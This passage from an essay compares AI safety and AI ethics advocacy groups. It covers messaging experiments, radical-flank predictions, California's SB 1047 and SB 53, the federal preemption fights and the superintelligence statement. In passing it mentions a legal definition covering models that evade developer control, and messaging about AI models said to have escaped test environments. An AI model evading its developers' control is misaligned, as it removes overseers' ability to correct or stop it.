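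Ethics advocates have a more plausible complaint about funding. The Inquirer reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade encouraging elite institutions to take extinction risks seriously. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the paper that the money flowing to opposing camps had polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist when they should pay more attention to civil rights. That would harm ethics groups. It is harder to show that they lost funding, because a donor who fears extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic research.

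Both camps have little money compared with the industry. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, estimate that civic groups working on AI safety, broadly defined, receive less than 0.1 per cent of global AI funding.

### Which harms move people to act?

Social Change Lab, which studied Just Stop Oil, has also tested which AI harms make people willing to campaign. Its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described experiments in which different participants would consider different harms and then could take a real action, such as signing a petition. The trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, and the researchers registered their plan in advance.

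*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but this does not prove that making people angrier would make more of them act.

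The order of the harms matters more than the gaps between their scores. If the index gives 100 to the harm that performed best, a score of 14 does not mean that extinction moved a seventh as many people. British participants in 2026 had also seen plenty of news about data centres, which may have made environmental harm easier to imagine.

An earlier test had a similar result for extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tried messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction performed worst in every demographic group. Jobs and children performed best, so the two tests differ on how well jobs work as a message. According to the essay, Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for extinction's poor showing: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, they find exponential change hard to grasp, and a story in which everyone dies leaves nobody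 to rescue.

These results make it unlikely that extinction campaigns are drawing many ordinary volunteers away from ethics groups. That could soon change if safety groups follow the research and campaign on jobs, children and data centres, because they would then be asking the same people as ethics groups for signatures. Ethics groups might gain a partner with more money, or lose members to an organisation that mainly wants their support for another cause.

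## What the research predicts for AI policy

Most of the evidence on radical flanks and splits comes from riots, blockades, peace campaigns and disputes over dams. Applying it to AI means guessing how closely the AI movement resembles those older movements, since it is younger and smaller and faces much richer companies. The research still suggests what to expect in several situations, and fights over AI law since 2023 offer a first check on those predictions.

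| Situation | Prediction | Basis | Strength | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful disruption near a moderate AI group | Little or no gain in the moderates' popularity, and little direct effect on policy | American flank experiments, German studies of blockades | Weak | Moderates lose support or meetings where people saw the protest |
| Violence or threats | Less support for the cause, and opponents blame moderates too | Wasow on riots, Chenoweth and Schock on armed groups | Moderate | Membership, access and policy hold up after an attack |
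| Public quarrel between two camps of similar radicalism | Neither camp looks milder, both lose time, and opponents gain arguments | Peace movement disputes, the Austrian experiment | Weak | One camp gains access or support by criticising the other |
| Separate campaigns for different rules | More concessions, most of them small | Olzak and Ryo on variety, Cunningham on separatists | Weak | Officials refuse one camp's rule because it leaves out the other's |
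| Joint campaign on one shared demand | A better chance of winning that demand | Steedly and Foley on allies, the June 12 Coalition | Moderate | Joint campaigns do no better than similar separate ones |
| Regulators with wide discretion | Protests combined with formal objections win delays | Grandy and Hiatt on hydropower | Weak | Decisions come just as fast with protests as without them |
| Regulators with narrow discretion | Protests make formal objections less effective | The same study, with fewer cases | Very weak | Objections work as well with protests as without them |

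The ratings describe how well each prediction is likely to carry over to AI. The first prediction is weaker than the American experiments alone would suggest, because the radicals in those experiments threw stones or animal blood, and lawful protesters contrast less with moderates. The prediction about violence has more support, although the 1992 Los Angeles riot shows that it can fail locally. The prediction about joint campaigns is based on protest groups from before 1945, but legislators in any period would plausibly find it harder to dismiss a demand when groups that usually disagree make it together.

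### California's two safety bills

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required companies that spent over $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. Three groups sponsored the bill: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. Because the last of these works mainly on economic power, the bill had some support from outside the safety camp from the start.

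Opponents still used the difference between the camps. In a letter to Wiener published by House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren objected that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. The L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a business lobby, soon praised Lofgren and repeated her complaint in similar words. The chamber used the ethics camp's concerns to oppose the bill, but its statement proposed no rule on discrimination or job losses.

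Wiener disputed Lofgren's description and said the risks were well documented. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied for Encode Justice that members of a gridlocked Congress were trying to obstruct a state ready to act. This dispute was between politicians, businesses and the bill's sponsors, so it is not evidence that ethics groups campaigned against the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. That resembles the ethics camp's complaint, but Newsom had other reasons to veto the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in AI companies, had argued that it would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in technology. Several California Democrats in Congress had also urged a veto, which Government Technology's *Members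 of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* describes as a rare intervention in state politics. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren welcomed the veto and stressed that AI rules should rest on empirical data and come from the federal government.

That same month Newsom signed two narrower AI bills, one requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and the other concerning the labelling of AI-generated content. Campaigners for different rules could evidently win some of them while the main safety bill failed. But the narrower laws cost companies less, which may explain their success better than who campaigned for them.

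On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project. The law makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

SB 53 may not be an example of a positive flank effect, even though it was milder than SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. Largely the same people pushed for both bills, so there was no separate moderate group for radicals to help. Newsom had also convened a panel of experts after the veto, and its report favoured transparency rules like those in SB 53.

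Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, while Guido Reichstadter was on hunger strike outside its offices, but the timing alone doesn't show whether the strike influenced the decision. The company had negotiated over SB 1047 a year before he arrived. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop building advanced AI, so the company probably didn't endorse a transparency law to placate him. Internal messages about the decision might settle whether the strike mattered.

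### A joint letter and a 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws to a large budget bill. The ban covered laws on bias and laws on catastrophic risk, so both camps had the same reason to oppose it.

The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Congress with more than 100 signatories, brought ethics and safety groups together. Signers included EPIC, Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) from the ethics side, and Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice) and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards, from the safety side. Their examples ranged from rental prices and biased medical decisions to cyberattacks and biological weapons. The signers expected to "undoubtedly disagree with each other" on other parts of the budget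 bill, but said they were united in opposing preemption.

DAIR's signature alongside those of safety groups is notable because its founder, Timnit Gebru, had taken part in one of the best-known quarrels between the camps two years earlier. In March 2023, Gebru and three co-authors publicly criticised an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They accused the letter's backers of hyping imaginary risks and neglecting the harm companies were already doing.

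The quarrel did not stop officials from acting, either. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required safety reporting for powerful models and instructed federal agencies on discrimination. Transformer counts the order among the successes of safety advocates who worked inside government, though President Trump later rescinded it. The order might have gone further if the camps had been on better terms, but their dispute did not leave both with nothing.

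Civil rights organisations also ran their own campaign against the moratorium. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of more than 240 groups, sent senators a letter with over 50 signatures. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) lists the NAACP, Color Of Change and Public Citizen among the signatories. The Leadership Conference had also signed the May letter, so it campaigned both jointly and separately.

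On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. This fits the prediction that a joint campaign on one demand does better, but the campaign also had powerful help. Axios reported opposition from both red and blue states. *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (California State Assembly, 2025) describes an earlier letter to Congress from more than 30 California legislators from both parties. Leicht gives much of the credit to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, who voiced populist opposition that Republicans had to take seriously. Leicht considers PauseAI's contribution tiny by comparison.

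The margin also overstates how many senators cared. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Senators could also remove the moratorium and keep the rest of the budget bill. The offers Cruz made to wavering senators in the last few days, when the result was still in doubt, would be a better guide to their opinions.

### A call to prohibit superintelligence

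The Future of Life Institute published a very different joint demand on 22 October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The preamble mentioned lost jobs, civil liberties and dignity as well as extinction. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

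No major government has adopted the prohibition on superintelligence, even though people from opposing political camps made that one clear demand together. This is some evidence against the idea that breadth and unity are enough. But the campaign against the moratorium asked for something very different. Senators could strike the moratorium with a single vote, while an effective prohibition on superintelligence would need several countries to give up a technology that their governments hope will make them richer and stronger.

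The statement is also a poor test of cooperation between safety and ethics groups, because individuals signed it on their own behalf. Signing the one-sentence statement did not commit them to share staff, money or a plan for getting it into law.

A radical demand may still help by making milder rules seem ordinary. Later laws did treat loss of control as a serious risk, as we would expect if the statement had this effect, but SB 53 had already done so. Newsom signed that law three weeks before the statement appeared, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developers' control. In experiments, Simpson and colleagues also found that extreme aims alone did little for moderates.

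### The preemption fights of 2026

In November 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were again trying to block states' AI laws, this time with new language. Supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, but the text that congressional leaders released on 7 December left it out. A few days later, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The coalition had kept Congress from acting, but it had no formal say over the president's order.

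In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would stop states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. In return, developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft defined catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses almost the same thresholds, so it had become a model for the federal proposal, which would replace it.

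Gupta's game suggests that an authority facing a divided movement will offer something to one part of it. The draft resembled such an offer because it gave the safety camp federal rules on catastrophic risk but took away states' power to pass rules either camp might want. But the two safety groups quoted in Roll Call rejected it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state.

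The camps worked partly together and partly separately. The Alliance for Secure AI signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), another letter with more than 100 signatories, alongside AI Now, Data & Society and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Unions, musicians and parents' groups made up much of the rest. ARI and Encode had signed the 2025 letter but not this one, though ARI's advertisements show that it did not support the draft.

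The letter's main argument explains why neither camp could easily accept the deal. Proponents said states could still regulate how companies deploy AI. The signers replied that the only reliable way to stop a model from doing something dangerous is to train it differently, and training is part of development. A company could therefore use the same clause to challenge both a state rule against helping someone build a bioweapon and one against denying loans because of race. Even a weak legal challenge might deter a state attorney general with a small budget.

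In July, Obernolte and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. It would require independent audits, incident reports and uniform national standards, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Civil rights groups meanwhile made different demands, though the two agendas shared an objection. The Leadership Conference (2026) asked a House Democratic commission to require bias testing, impose liability for AI systems with discriminatory effects, and leave out preemption.

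Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. The opposition coalition was not solely responsible for the delay. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry groups also disliked the June draft, and Congress had little time left before the elections.

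### Blaming the whole movement for an attack

After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, some officials and technology investors blamed critics of AI in general. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a White House figure saying that "doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite". The same word appeared in the headline over the report by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*. Such a broad label lets a speaker spread blame without naming an organisation that could deny the charge.

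The man suspected of firebombing Sam Altman's home had a slight connection to PauseAI. He had joined its public online chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI said he had no other role, and it condemned the attack. Even so, Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, soon wrote about both groups as organisations that faced questions. Anyone can join an open chat server, so a movement that recruits this way can't avoid all such links.

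The attempt to link moderates to the attack fits the prediction about violence, but the expected damage to policy did not follow. Less than two months later, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of advanced models, and the Great American AI Act appeared days after that. Officials were also reacting to AI models' growing ability to hack computer systems, which may have outweighed any harm from the attack. Nobody measured whether moderate safety groups lost members, donations or meetings that spring.

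### Should safety advocates build a popular movement?

Guilt by association is central to Leicht's September 2025 case against a popular AI safety movement. He accepts that radical activists can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly distinct. He thinks this is unlikely in AI safety because the same funders might pay for both the protesters and the policy organisations. Few people know the field well, so a protest could be the first thing many people learn about it.

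Leicht also worries that officials would discount popular support if donors had organised it. He argues that the opposition to the moratorium impressed senators because it looked genuine. If donors had spent the previous year organising it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the phone calls as a paid campaign. Trump administration officials were already watching where safety groups got their money and ignoring advice they could trace to the main funders.

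Leicht's other objection is that a movement may struggle to change its demands as quickly as AI changes which safety policies are useful. A campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, for instance, would have been unworkable by 2025. Supporters who have marched for one demand may see a new one as a betrayal. They also can't see whether a policy is reducing the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths. Leicht expects more familiar causes, such as jobs or hostility to large companies, to take over. He prefers narrow groups with a constituency of their own, and praises Encode for combining youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material.

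PauseAI's da Rui and Fournes answer many of these worries in their case for a movement. They mainly argue that politicians who already agree with safety experts have no political reason to act. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with PauseAI's position at its Brussels conference but asked for more public support. Organised voters could make it politically safer for such politicians to back any serious safety law, not only a pause.

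PauseAI relies on rules to guard against drift. Local chapters must follow a charter and a code of conduct, and PauseAI can withdraw their right to use its name. It promises to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence, and warns that the damage could be catastrophic if it acts too slowly. It partly concedes Leicht's point about changing demands. It would support a better policy than a pause if one emerged, but says a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list.

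The research offers good evidence for Leicht's claim that moderates need to look distinct, though nobody has tested whether sharing a funder makes people lump two groups together. His warning about paid support is plausible but has less evidence behind it. ARI openly paid for advertisements in 2026, and preemption still had not passed by September. Da Rui and Fournes have good reason to think that politicians respond to voters, but one politician's request for support does not show that a few thousand volunteers could change a vote.

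A popular movement may also have to choose between size and focus. In July and August 2026 the firm Engagious tested messages in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with jobs, data centres, children and privacy, then moving to AI models that have already escaped their test environments, and only then to catastrophe. Focus groups can't show whether people would join a campaign. But if the message works, it will bring in many people who care mostly about the opening issues, and Leicht expects safety advocates to lose control of their movement in this way.

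According to Transformer, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab suggests that safety and ethics groups could meet regularly to look for a common aim, like the one climate groups share of slowing global warming. Opposition to preemption has come closest so far to being such an aim. The groups could cooperate on it without agreeing on which risk mattered most, but it did not commit them to any particular rule once the states had kept their powers.

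### How the predictions compare with the cases

| Prediction about | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful disruption | Cannot test | Nobody measured opinion of moderate AI groups before and after the hunger strikes |
| Violence or threats | Fits in part | Opponents blamed moderates, but federal safety proposals still advanced |
| A public quarrel | Mostly contradicted | The 2023 dispute prevented neither Biden's order nor the joint letter of 2025 |
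| Separate campaigns | Mixed | California passed narrower AI laws in 2024, but Lofgren used the absence of other rules against SB 1047 |
| A joint campaign | Fits for blocking a measure, not for winning a new one | The Senate dropped the moratorium, but no major government adopted the superintelligence ban |
| Wide or narrow discretion | Cannot test | The main decisions came from legislators and a governor, not regulators |

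The joint campaigns' record is less impressive than it looks, because stopping a law in the United States is much easier than passing one. Suppose a bill has to get through a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, with a 50 per cent chance at each step. It will become law about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴), so its opponents will win 94 per cent of the time even if they do nothing. If a joint campaign cuts the chance at each step to 40 per cent, the opponents will win 97 per cent of the time, a difference too small to detect from a few bills. A campaign for a new law that raised the chance at each step to 60 per cent would increase its success rate from 6 to 13 per cent, so it would still usually fail.

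The 2025 Senate vote is better evidence than the stalled bills of 2026 because the Senate had to decide to remove the moratorium. The moratorium had already passed the House as part of a budget bill that Republicans badly wanted to enact, so it would probably have become law if nobody had objected. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, could fail simply because Congress ran out of time.

Researchers may be able to test the predictions about regulators if Congress gives an agency more power over AI. The Great American AI Act would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write rules on audits. Protesters could then pressure officials with some discretion, while moderate groups commented on the proposed rules. Researchers can already study local officials, who decide whether to approve data centres and some of whom have far more freedom to refuse than others. Comparing how protests affect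 approval times in different places would help to show whether the hydropower results carry over.
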